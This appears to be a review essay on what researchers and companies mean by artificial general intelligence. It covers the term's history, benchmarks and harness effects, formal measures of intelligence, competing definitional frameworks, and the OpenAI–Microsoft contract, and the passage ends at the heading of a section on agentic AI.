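# Artificial general intelligence and agentic AI: what reviews mean by the terms and whether the evidence supports the claimed trajectory

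## The terms and the claim under test

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with human-level or better competence across a wide range of tasks. Definitions differ on how wide the range must be, how high the level must be, and which test would decide whether a system qualifies. *Artificial general intelligence*, an overview from the engineers' professional body IEEE, describes AGI as a research objective, not an existing technology, and says there is no agreed test for whether a system has achieved it. In September 2026, however, the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia both said that AGI was here. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition or a test.

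Narrow AI, the contrasting term, means a system competent only in the task or domain it was built or trained for. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2024) gives the example of a chess program and an algebra program, neither of which can do the other's task. It describes AGI as the attempt to make one system do most or all such tasks in a coordinated way. The standard example of narrow AI is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It searched 200 million positions a second and scored them with rules its engineers had written by hand. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), its skill at chess did not carry over to anything else.

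Generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. George Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* illustrates this with a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which could barely put a sentence together but were general because a user could ask them about nearly anything.

### Where the term came from

The goal of building artificial general intelligence is older than the term. According to *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023), when John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955, he had in mind machines that think, learn and reason as people do. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected that within three to eight years a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person, able to read Shakespeare, tell jokes,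 play office politics, fight and grease a car. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes both predictions in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* (2024) and observes that the following decades produced only narrow successes. Researchers turned to what worked, and "AI" came to mean solving one type of problem at a time.

The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" was outside AI research, in physicist Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper on future arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He meant systems that match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and could replace people wherever industry or the military needs human intelligence, whether in running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. He did not require them to be conscious.

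AI researchers arrived at the phrase "artificial general intelligence" independently of Gubrud. Around 2002 Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful, broadly capable AI, and their only title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that he emailed friends for title ideas and that Shane Legg, a former employee of his, proposed the phrase. Somebody pointed out Gubrud's paper to him a few years later. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* instead credits Goertzel, Legg and Peter Voss jointly. The obvious alternative, "strong AI", already had a meaning in philosophy, where John Searle had used it for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. Goertzel also objected to its opposite, "weak AI", as a label for a program as good at chess as Deep Blue. He liked that "general" echoed the "g factor", the single quantity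 psychologists infer because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He conceded that the word overstates what any real system can do, since every system handles some kinds of problem better than others.

*Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) recounts how a conference series that began in 2006 spread the term AGI among researchers. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, said in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that the term worked as a pejorative, dividing the field into people with a worthy goal and people wasting their time, although some of the "narrow" work, such as that on games, later helped the whole field advance.

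### From any task to cognitive tasks

Early definitions included physical work. Minsky's machine would be able to grease a car. In 2005 Nils Nilsson tied human-level AI to automating most of the tasks people do for pay. The coffee test of 2010, usually attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to walk into an average American home, find what it needs and make a cup of coffee. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists these and many other definitions by date, and physical work appears less often in the later ones. Gary Marcus still included the coffee test among five tasks in 2022, but a system needs to pass only three of them, so it could qualify without passing the coffee test.

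Mitchell attributes the change to experience. Researchers found it much easier to build a system that wins at chess or answers questions than a robot that folds laundry or fixes plumbing, so they narrowed the definition to "cognitive tasks". She told Scientific American that AGI later came to mean whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. She reads OpenAI's 2018 definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", in the same way, taking "most" to allow the exclusion of physical jobs. That is an interpretation, since the definition does not mention physical work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) explicitly leaves out motor skills and touch because it is meant to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and actuators.

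There are respectable reasons for the narrower scope, but it moved the goal towards things that computers were already good at, so some of the apparent progress towards AGI since 1970 is a change of definition. Meanwhile, the required level of ability has tended to rise. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence, or AI well beyond human ability.

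### How the present systems work

Most current claims about AGI concern large language models. A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In training, the program predicts the next word of a text, and an algorithm then shifts the weights slightly to make the actual word more probable. Training repeats this step over an enormous quantity of text. To answer a question, the model predicts a word, adds it to the text and predicts the next. Agüera y Arcas argues that predicting words is a special task, though it looks as narrow as chess, because good prediction takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar, and because there is no limit to the requests a person can put into words.

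Developers then train the model further with reinforcement learning, in which a system makes attempts and an algorithm strengthens whatever earned a reward. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, received its reward for winning. Language models can receive what *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls "verifiable rewards", which are given for answers that a computer can check. The model writes many attempts at a mathematics problem or a piece of code. A checker compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the code against tests, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. The method needs a reliable checker, and many exist for mathematics and programming, but none exists for qualities such as the tact of a letter to a grieving client. Most tests of AI also depend on answers that are easy to mark, so test scores may well improve faster than performance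 on work that is hard to mark.

An agent is a system, now usually a language model with tools, that takes a series of actions towards a goal and responds to what happens. It runs in a loop. The model writes an instruction, such as a web search or a command to send an email. Ordinary software carries out the instruction and returns the result as text, which the model reads before writing the next instruction. The CBS News glossary *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know* distinguishes an agent from a chatbot by its ability to complete several steps without a person's input at each one. Reviews use "agentic AI" for systems of one or more agents that plan and act over many steps with little human direction, though they differ on what distinguishes agentic AI from an agent.

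### How researchers test them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. A saturated benchmark can show that systems have passed a certain point, but not how far past it they are or how fast they are improving.

A score also depends on the harness, the software around the model in a test, which determines what input the model receives, which tools it has and what information it keeps between steps. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments in which an agent has to work out the goal without written instructions. The AGI Society cites two scores on it for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness of ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, and 99.9% with a harness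 that preserved its reasoning state from one request to the next. With the second harness, the benchmark has practically no room left to rank better systems above Astra.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Chess is the classic example of a test that lacked it. Mitchell recalls that some scholars expected a machine to need general, human-level intelligence to beat people at chess, but machines won without it. Exams raise the same problem today. In people, a high mark on a bar exam goes together with other abilities that the exam does not test. A model with the same mark may lack those abilities, and its training text may have included similar questions. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues raise the problem for benchmarks of "language understanding", which may not measure understanding. They call it external validity, a term psychologists more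 often use for whether a result holds in other settings.

### The path that reviews and companies describe

Reviews of agentic AI tend to describe the field's history as a series of stages. *Emergence of Agentic AI* (Haque, Ridoy and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest version, describing the limitations of each stage and the advance that overcame them.

| Stage | Period | Limitations | Advance that led to the next stage |
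|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic AI | 1950s to 1970s | Hand-written knowledge, no learning | Statistical methods that learn from data |
| Statistical learning | 1980s to 2010s | Needs masses of labelled data, generalises poorly | Generative models that learn from unlabelled data |
| Generative AI | 2010s to present | Plausible but false output, no ability to act | Language models that call outside tools |
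| AI agents | 2020s to present | Narrow tasks, limited awareness of context | Several agents that work together |
| Agentic AI | Emerging | Conflicting goals, communication costs, open safety questions | None given |

Other reviews describe much the same sequence with different dates. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) counts six stages and starts the agentic one in 2024, while *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* starts it in 2025. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) calls agentic AI "widely regarded as the next stage" after generative AI, and *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same transition as the common theme of the surveys of 2025. This agreement is weaker support than it looks because the reviews probably rest on much of the same literature. The table also contains no measurements, and a list of stages arranges the past so that each stage appears to remedy the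 one before.

The table does not reach AGI either; that last step comes from other sources. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) defines three levels: "embryonic" AGI, which equals or beats people on particular benchmark tasks, with OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 as the example; "superhuman" AGI, which can fully replace people in real-world tasks; and "ultimate" AGI, which no longer takes human effort to build. A system can therefore count as embryonic AGI even if it does no job unaided, and the paper describes its own levels as abstract. Companies speak of a path to AGI more freely. In May 2024, Scientific American reported OpenAI's announcement that it was training a model to bring the "next level of capabilities" on the way to AGI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also refers to a path, but says that the lack of empirical grounding makes it hard for researchers to communicate how far anyone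 has progressed along it.

### Breadth, growth and arrival

The story of the path runs together three claims that researchers can test separately.

Breadth is the claim that present systems are competent across many kinds of task. It could be true even if those systems had not improved for years. A long list of passed tests supports the claim only if the tests differ from one another and the systems also succeed at tasks that were not in their training data. Otherwise, the systems may have many narrow skills or may have memorized the answers.

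Growth is the claim that measured capability rises at a steady or increasing rate. Testing it requires a scale on which equal steps represent equal gains in capability. A percentage score is a poor scale because it must flatten as it nears 100, even if the systems keep improving. The test also requires constant measurement conditions. If ARC Prize had published Astra's 62.7% one month and its 99.9% the next without mentioning that the harness had changed, readers would have mistaken the effect of different software for a large gain in ability.

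The claim of arrival is that continued growth will reach AGI, or has already reached it. The forecast requires that the trend continue and that someone specify where on the scale AGI begins, because a quantity can double every year and still be far from that threshold or have no known relation to it. The claim about the present requires only a definition of AGI and evidence that a system meets it. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* discusses a commentary in *Nature* in which four academics argue this way, holding that generally intelligent systems already exist by reasonable standards. Someone with a stricter definition can accept all of their evidence and reject the conclusion.

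Human ability tests and tests on unfamiliar tasks mainly provide evidence about breadth. Combined benchmark scores mainly provide evidence about breadth and growth, and timed tasks mainly about growth. Records of real work are mainly evidence about whether either carries over from tests to jobs. Surveys of experts mainly provide evidence about arrival.

In this field, "survey" can mean a literature review or a poll of experts. In a paper's title it usually means a review. Haque and colleagues searched two databases for papers from 2021 to 2025, screened the 4,130 records in stages to select 72 articles, and added 22 more by snowball sampling, which uses the articles already selected to find others. They included conceptual papers as well as experimental ones, so their review describes what researchers have written about agentic AI and only partly what the systems can do. A poll asks experts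 for dates or probabilities and reports the spread of their answers. Such opinions can be well informed and still wrong by decades, as were Minsky's eight-year forecast, which expired in 1978, and Simon's twenty-year forecast, which expired in 1985.

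## What recent reviews mean by AGI

Definitions of AGI differ in what they measure. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) groups them by what counts as achieving AGI: performing tasks, replacing jobs, reaching a place on a scale of levels, matching the human profile of mental abilities, or learning efficiently. A sixth position sets no threshold. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) instead groups definitions by whether they are based on breadth of tasks, ability to learn new tasks, a list of capabilities, or a single underlying mechanism. Grouping by achievement has the advantage that each group requires its own kind of evidence.

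Most of the definitions compare machines with people, but most leave open which people and which tasks to use, how much help the system may have, how reliable it must be, and whether physical work counts. A different choice on any of these can change whether a given system qualifies as AGI.

### Task performance

Google DeepMind's short definition of AGI is "AI that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Microsoft says AGI is commonly seen as the point at which an AI can "match human performance at all tasks". *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Vu Khan, 2026) quotes both and notes that "human" could mean the best person at each task, a person picked at random, or an average over everyone. These standards differ widely. Most adults have never drafted a contract, so a system could draft contracts better than the average adult and still not draft them well enough for a law firm.

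The word "cognitive" excludes physical work from Google DeepMind's definition, while Microsoft's "all tasks" appears to include it. Neither definition specifies whether a person may guide the system or how often it may fail. Gary Marcus's 2022 definition, collected by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, is unusual in requiring "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". Another definition in the same collection is much stricter, requiring an AI to perform every human cognitive skill better than the smartest humans.

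Definitions of this kind are practical because they refer to something observable. If a system produces expert work across a wide range of paid tasks, demanding further proof of generality can look like metaphysics. The weakness of these definitions is that whoever claims a system is AGI usually chooses the tasks. Fletcher and Vu Khan report that Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, has speculated that some current models have reached a kind of AGI, reasoning that Anthropic's model Claude writes code about as well as the company's top engineers. That is evidence only about programming, and excelling at one task is not enough to make a system AGI. Search engines, for example, have recalled facts better than any person for at least a decade without being called AGI.

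### Economic substitution

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI in terms of work instead of tasks, requiring it to be "highly autonomous" and to outperform people at "most economically valuable work". The comparison is with people who do a job for a living, a stricter standard than the average adult, but the Charter does not specify how skilled those workers are. "Most" could refer to occupations, hours or wages, and "outperform" could mean better work or cheaper work of the same quality. The Charter also gives no test for autonomy.

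Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has proposed settling some of this with what he calls the Economic Turing Test. An AI agent does a job, and it passes if the employer would hire it without knowing it is an AI. Mann would say that "transformative AI", a term he prefers to AGI, exists when agents can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. Some forecasters use a threshold of more than 90% of the economic roles that existed in 2025. They count a role if AI could fill it, whether or not any employer has adopted the AI, so applying this threshold requires a judgement of what is feasible as well as employment statistics.

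Economic definitions are attractive because they measure an effect people care about, but Aguilera Briones objects that economic value is not a property of a mind. A system can displace workers because it is cheap and easy to copy, without matching their understanding, and it can match people at things nobody pays for. An economic definition is therefore reasonable for forecasting jobs but poor for supporting claims about intelligence.

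### Levels of depth and breadth

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) replaced the single threshold with a grid that rates systems on performance, meaning how well they do compared with people, and generality, meaning the range of tasks on which they do that well. The Google DeepMind team examined nine earlier formulations of AGI and drew six principles from them, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises. A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it. It should cover both generality and performance, and deal with both cognitive tasks and metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill. It should require the potential to do a task, not deployment in the economy. It should use tasks that resemble those of real life and describe a path as well as an endpoint.

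| Level | Required performance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | ChatGPT and Gemini in 2023 (general) |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | AlphaGo (narrow) |
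| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | |

The fifth version of *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* renamed level 4 "Exceptional". Each level applies to both narrow and general systems, so AlphaGo could rank far above ChatGPT in performance even though only ChatGPT counted as a form of AGI. "Competent AGI" is the level closest to what earlier writers meant by AGI, and according to Aguilera Briones, the paper placed no public system there. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), read the framework as placing the systems of about 2024 at "Emerging". Developers have since replaced those systems several times.

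The grid answers more of the open questions than a one-line definition does. It specifies which people a system is compared with, grades autonomy on a separate scale, and treats physical ability as adding to generality but not necessary for it. However, Scientific American pointed out that the paper does not list the tasks, set how many a system must master to count as general, or give a method for measuring the human skill levels. Morris told the magazine that choosing the right tasks was still "an active area of research". Without a fixed list of tasks, two evaluators could both follow the rules and place the same system on different levels.

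Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead criticize the paper for grading performance in steps but generality only as "narrow" or "general", although a system that handles twelve kinds of task is more general than one that handles two. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks for agents, reports that they propose five degrees of generality based on the number and variety of tasks a system masters.

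Other scales define their levels differently. OpenAI's five-tier scale, which Fortune (2024) compared with DeepMind's, includes AI that can do the "work of an organization", a level that DeepMind's scale lacks. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) attaches numbers to its levels. Its "Baby AGI", for example, must improve in several domains at or above a set rate, κ*, measured as capability gained per unit of resource. The evaluator must publish κ* before the audit, but κ* can be any number above zero, so the threshold can be just as arbitrary as a verbal one.

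### A match to the human ability profile

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as a system that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses ten of the broad domains of mental ability in Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from the results of human mental tests. A system has to match the adult in all ten, so an enormous vocabulary cannot make up for an inability to store new memories. This is a much stronger requirement than being "better than an educated adult at many tasks".

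*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Google DeepMind's 2026 sequel to the levels paper, uses a different set of ten categories. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and the executive functions that control planning and inhibition. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Evaluators would give the same tasks to the AI system and to a large sample of people, under the same conditions, and report what percentage of the people the system outperforms on each faculty.

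The sample would represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, whereas Morris and colleagues had used skilled adults. The new standard may be much easier to beat on a specialised task such as programming, because most people who finished secondary school have no training in it. Morris and Legg worked on both papers, which suggests that the choice of comparison group is unsettled even within one laboratory.

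The 2026 framework evaluates a system together with its built-in tools, because companies often do not disclose how the parts fit together and users receive the whole system. It acknowledges that this is like concluding that a person has become more intelligent after being given a calculator. The framework counts producing motor movements as part of generation, so it partly covers physical ability, and it treats speed separately. It also reports large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, so evaluators cannot yet fully profile any system.

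Ability profiles are based on a century of experience in testing people, which makes the procedures easy to reproduce. But that experience does not show that the tests measure the same abilities in a machine. For example, a memory test is designed for people who cannot keep the entire text in front of them, while a machine may be able to.

### Formal definitions and the efficiency of learning

Some researchers have tried to define intelligence without a human comparison. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, after surveying some 70 informal definitions, condensed them into the statement that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they turned this into a formula:

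Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E

- Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of the agent π. An agent here is any rule for choosing actions on the basis of what has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, such as a game or a maze, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate and whose total reward stays within a limit.
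- V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A simple environment has a short program.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment receives in the sum. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million.

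Calculating an agent's intelligence would require putting it in every environment in E, multiplying its expected reward in each by that environment's weight, and adding up the results. Nobody can do this, because E is infinite and no program can calculate K for every case. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore calls the measure a theoretical definition unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly, and looks for a version that can be run.

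*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises two further objections. The length of the shortest program depends on the "reference machine" that runs it (loosely, the programming language), so two evaluators using different machines can weight the same environment differently. The weights also fall so fast with program length that environments with programs longer than 100 bits hardly affect the result, although almost all environments are more complex than that. The formula therefore avoids the need to specify which humans to use as a standard, but requires a choice of reference machine. It still specifies the range of tasks fully, which no verbal definition does.

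François Chollet, an AI researcher, objects to measuring what a system can do in the first place. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argues that a developer can produce high skill at almost anything by supplying enough practice or enough built-in knowledge, and that such a system may be unable to cope with anything new. Skill is only the output of intelligence. He defines intelligence itself as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking account of what the system knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how far it had to generalise. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses the idea as a ratio, with the speed of learning on top and everything the system had to start with or was given underneath. With the difficulty of generalising added, a simplified form of the calculation is:

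I = average over tasks T in the scope of [ S(T) × D(T) / (P(T) + X(T)) ]

- I is the intelligence of the system over the chosen scope.
- T is one task, and the scope is the set of tasks to which the measurement applies.
- S(T) is the level of skill the system reaches on the task.
- D(T) is the generalisation difficulty, which is higher the less the task resembles what the system has already met.
- P(T) stands for priors, the knowledge relevant to the task that the system had before it started, including any that its designers built in.
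- X(T) is the experience it used while learning the task.

Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge of an unfamiliar board game and reach the same strength, one after 100 games and the other after a million. The first scores far higher on this measure because it needed less experience. For a large language model, the denominator also includes the relevant parts of its training text, whether one calls them priors or experience. A model trained on thousands of solved examples of a problem therefore gets little credit for solving another of the same kind.

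Chollet's full version expresses these quantities in terms of algorithmic information theory, the field that Kolmogorov complexity comes from. The evaluator must still choose which tasks to include. Chollet chooses tasks that humans can do and would give human and machine test-takers similar starting knowledge, so his measure again relies on a comparison with humans. His ARC-AGI benchmarks, which use puzzles that people find easy, are a practical substitute for the full calculation. With a similar aim, Pei Wang defined intelligence in 2019 as the capacity to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources.

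Two criticisms of Chollet's approach seem right. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is all we ordinarily mean by the word. A person who knows a great deal and reasons well with it is surely showing intelligence, even if acquiring the knowledge took decades. The second criticism is that a set of puzzles may measure only an aptitude for that kind of puzzle. Chollet's formula also produces a score without specifying how high it must be to count as AGI.

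### Refusal to set a threshold

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." She argues that abilities can work against one another, so no single kind of intelligence could be best at everything. For example, young children's flexible, changing brains help them learn quickly but also make them bad at long-term planning. This argument counts against the possibility of a perfect all-round mind, but less against that of a system that is adequate at most things, as many people are.

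Others refuse because they think a definition of intelligence always reflects values. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thinks IQ tests reflect what a culture values at a given time. Schoolchildren now learn calculus and programming, which were beyond almost everyone a few centuries ago, but he does not conclude that they are more intelligent than their ancestors. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and co-authors argued in 2024 that disagreements about AGI are partly about which abilities and futures are worth pursuing, so a shared definition may not be desirable.

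Researchers can measure many particular abilities without defining AGI, but this leaves no definition for a company, court or legislature that already relies on the term.

### How recent reviews handle the disagreement

Recent reviews rarely choose one definition and defend it. Fletcher and Vu Khan compare companies' definitions with researchers' and find that the research definitions put more weight on adaptation, transfer to new conditions and action with limited resources. They conclude that AGI is a contested area of research, not a milestone that the "winning" company can declare. They also regard company definitions as political tools that draw attention to whatever suits the business. The definitions do differ in ways that fit the interests of those who wrote them, but this doesn't show why the companies chose them.

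Kriuk instead redefines "narrow", applying it to any system that a person has to adapt whenever its circumstances change, however many tasks it can do. Writing a new prompt counts as adapting the system, so most large language models are narrow by this definition. The redefinition draws attention to human help, which ordinary definitions tend to overlook. But "narrow" now describes a system's lack of independence rather than its limited range of tasks, and a reader who does not notice the change will think that Kriuk and the developers disagree about what the models can do.

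Aguilera Briones goes furthest, by evaluating the definitions themselves. The question is whether a definition could work as a public standard, one that lets independent judges decide whether a system qualifies. To enter the corpus, a definition had to be precise enough to show what it measures and had to come from a named author, laboratory or standards body. It also had to have appeared in a peer-reviewed venue or formal technical report, or to be the working position of an influential organisation. From each family one example then received a score of high, partial or low on five criteria:

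- Operationalizability: whether the definition leads to a test on whose result competent judges would agree.
- Generality: whether it demands breadth over areas fixed in advance, or success in conditions for which the system was not prepared.
- Explicitness on autonomy: whether it states that a system must act on its own, need not, or can do so by degrees.
- Reference standard: whether it says precisely whom or what the system must match.
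- Procedural stability: whether the same rule gives comparable results over time.

A sixth part is an unscored audit of who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies it and who may revise it.

As a test case, Aguilera Briones combines common arguments into the claim that current generative systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. "Current" here means the systems covered by the paper's sources from 2024 and 2025.

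| Family and example scored | Operational | General | Autonomy | Reference | Stable | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance (composite wording) | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
| Economic substitution (OpenAI's Charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undecided without evidence on jobs |
| Levels (Morris and colleagues) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No, "Emerging" only |
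| Ability profile (*A Definition of AGI*) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No, because of weak memory |
| Learning efficiency (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No, because of low ARC-AGI scores |
| Refusal | Low | – | – | – | – | Declines to answer |

Only the performance family of definitions could support the claim, because the claim uses the phrase "well-educated adult", which suggests a demanding comparison across a whole ability profile, but applies it to a selection of tasks. A defender can reply that the stricter definitions require the wrong things, since a system that does most of what an educated adult is paid to do should not be disqualified for lacking human-like memory. Aguilera Briones accepts this as a legitimate argument about which definition to adopt, as long as its proponents make it openly.

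Two problems make the scores themselves hard to rely on. First, one author chose the corpus, wrote the criteria and did all the scoring, and the paper acknowledges that nobody has tested whether other judges would agree. Second, the example used to score the performance family is a composite that Aguilera Briones wrote without a list of tasks, a specified human comparison group or any mention of autonomy, and it scored low for lacking them. The criticism is fair to real definitions such as Google DeepMind's, which omit nearly as much, but a performance definition with a fixed set of tasks and a named comparison group would have scored higher.

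The verdicts also go out of date faster than the criteria. The verdict on learning efficiency is based on a best competition score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the later ARC-AGI-3 are much higher, so the same assessment might have a different result today.

### Whether "human-level" can mean anything definite

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that "human-level" has no fixed reference. People differ in ability, education, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed set of human tasks, method for combining different abilities into one level, or allowance of time or resources. Even an agreed human standard would not define generality, because people are not strictly general. They are adapted to a limited range of circumstances and fail at long arithmetic that a cheap machine does instantly.

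Majumdar also finds problems with other one-sentence definitions. If AGI means a machine that can solve every problem, it is impossible, because mathematicians have proved that no program can solve some problems. If the definition leaves out the impossible problems, its meaning depends on which problems remain. Defining AGI as a machine that can learn anything conflicts with the "no free lunch" theorems, which state that all learning methods perform equally well when averaged over every conceivable task, so a method that does better than others on some tasks must do worse on the rest.

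Majumdar therefore treats AGI as a relation, written AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B). A is the system, and T is the set of tasks. μ (mu) is the task distribution, which gives the probability that each task comes up. Π (pi) is the rule for scoring performance, and B is the budget of computing power, memory, practice, time and tool use. A system has the property if it meets nine conditions, including breadth, adaptation within a task, transfer from earlier tasks, robustness to small changes and accurate confidence in its own answers. On this view, the statement "A is AGI" is undefined, and so neither true nor false, if any of the terms after the bar is missing.

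The proof that the result depends on μ uses a system that does one task well and another badly. The system passes if only the first task comes up and fails if only the second does. The proof is correct, but the same argument applies to a good driver who has never driven on ice. We can still say useful things about good drivers because we know roughly what roads they will drive on.

In a second theorem, Majumdar claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mixture of tasks can make a system lose its AGI status. This would be more damaging if it held as stated, but the proof does not support "arbitrarily small". The breadth condition allows the system to fail on some share of tasks, say 10%, and the proof requires a change larger than that share. More generally, changing a given percentage of the mixture can raise the failure rate by at most that many percentage points, so a system that fails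 on 2% of tasks will still meet a 10% limit after any change that affects less than 8% of the mixture. An arbitrarily small change can disqualify only a system that is already at the limit.

Majumdar also proves that no computer program could correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is AGI based on its description. The proof applies Rice's theorem, a standard result in computer science that holds for every non-trivial property of what programs do. Software engineers routinely work under this limit, which rules out a perfect universal certifier but does not stop anyone from gathering strong evidence about one system by testing it.

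The best reply to the argument about "human-level" is that a vague term can have clear cases. No particular number of hairs separates a bald man from one who is not, yet a man with no hair is bald. "Tall" depends on a comparison group, but someone of 2.20 metres is tall in any human population. Similarly, a pocket calculator is clearly not a general intelligence, whichever humans and tasks one picks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* describes a possible clear case on the other side, a system that scores at or above the 99th percentile of its human sample on all ten faculties. It would match almost anyone in the sample at almost anything tested, so the choice between the average and the educated adult would hardly matter. According to the paper, even this result would need further scrutiny before anyone drew a conclusion, because no sample captures the full range of human ability, and people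 who think that AGI must be able to do physical tasks such as plumbing would want those tested too.

The reply shows that the term is still usable, but it does little to settle the present dispute. When a system is far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, whether it counts as AGI depends on which people and tasks are chosen for the comparison. Majumdar is right that a claim of AGI for such a system should specify the tasks, scoring rule and budget. A predicted date for AGI should specify them too, and Majumdar calls it a category error when it does not. Expert polls usually supply a definition, and they avoid this error to the extent that the definition is precise.

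### When a contract depended on the definition

OpenAI and Microsoft tied commercial rights to the arrival of AGI. Under their partnership, Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, was not to benefit from any AGI that OpenAI built. OpenAI therefore stood to regain control of its most valuable technology once AGI existed, while Microsoft had reason to prefer that AGI arrive late. According to Aguilera Briones, drawing on press reports and the companies' later disclosures, the terms in force from 2019 left OpenAI to determine whether AGI had been reached, even though it had a large stake in the answer.

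The Charter's "most economically valuable work" is hard to apply in a contract, for the reasons given above. Fletcher and Vu Khan cite an account of leaked documents in which the companies had agreed on a more easily measured threshold, under which OpenAI could not declare AGI until its technology had generated $100 billion in profits. This is a very weak measure of intelligence, because a popular narrow product could earn that much, while a brilliant system that was too expensive to run never would. It is also unclear which profits a system would count as having "generated".

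In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI changed the arrangement. Aguilera Briones, citing Microsoft's announcement, reports that Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and to offering OpenAI's models to developers through its Azure cloud, until AGI. OpenAI would still declare when it had reached AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. This dealt with the conflict of interest and left the panel to decide what "AGI" meant.

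A further amendment in April 2026 made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and the remaining payments between the companies independent of any technological milestone, so a declaration of AGI now has much less effect on their commercial relationship. The announcements gave no reason for the change and left it unclear whether the panel still has a role.

The two companies could rewrite their definition when it no longer suited them, but others who rely on the term can't do that so easily. In his lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk asked a court to accept that GPT-4 and two of its successors were already a form of AGI. Legislators face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Pei Wang told Scientific American that a regulation to fit all the definitions of AGI is "simply impossible", so legislators who use the term have to choose one definition and specify what evidence would satisfy it.

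## What recent reviews mean by agentic AI

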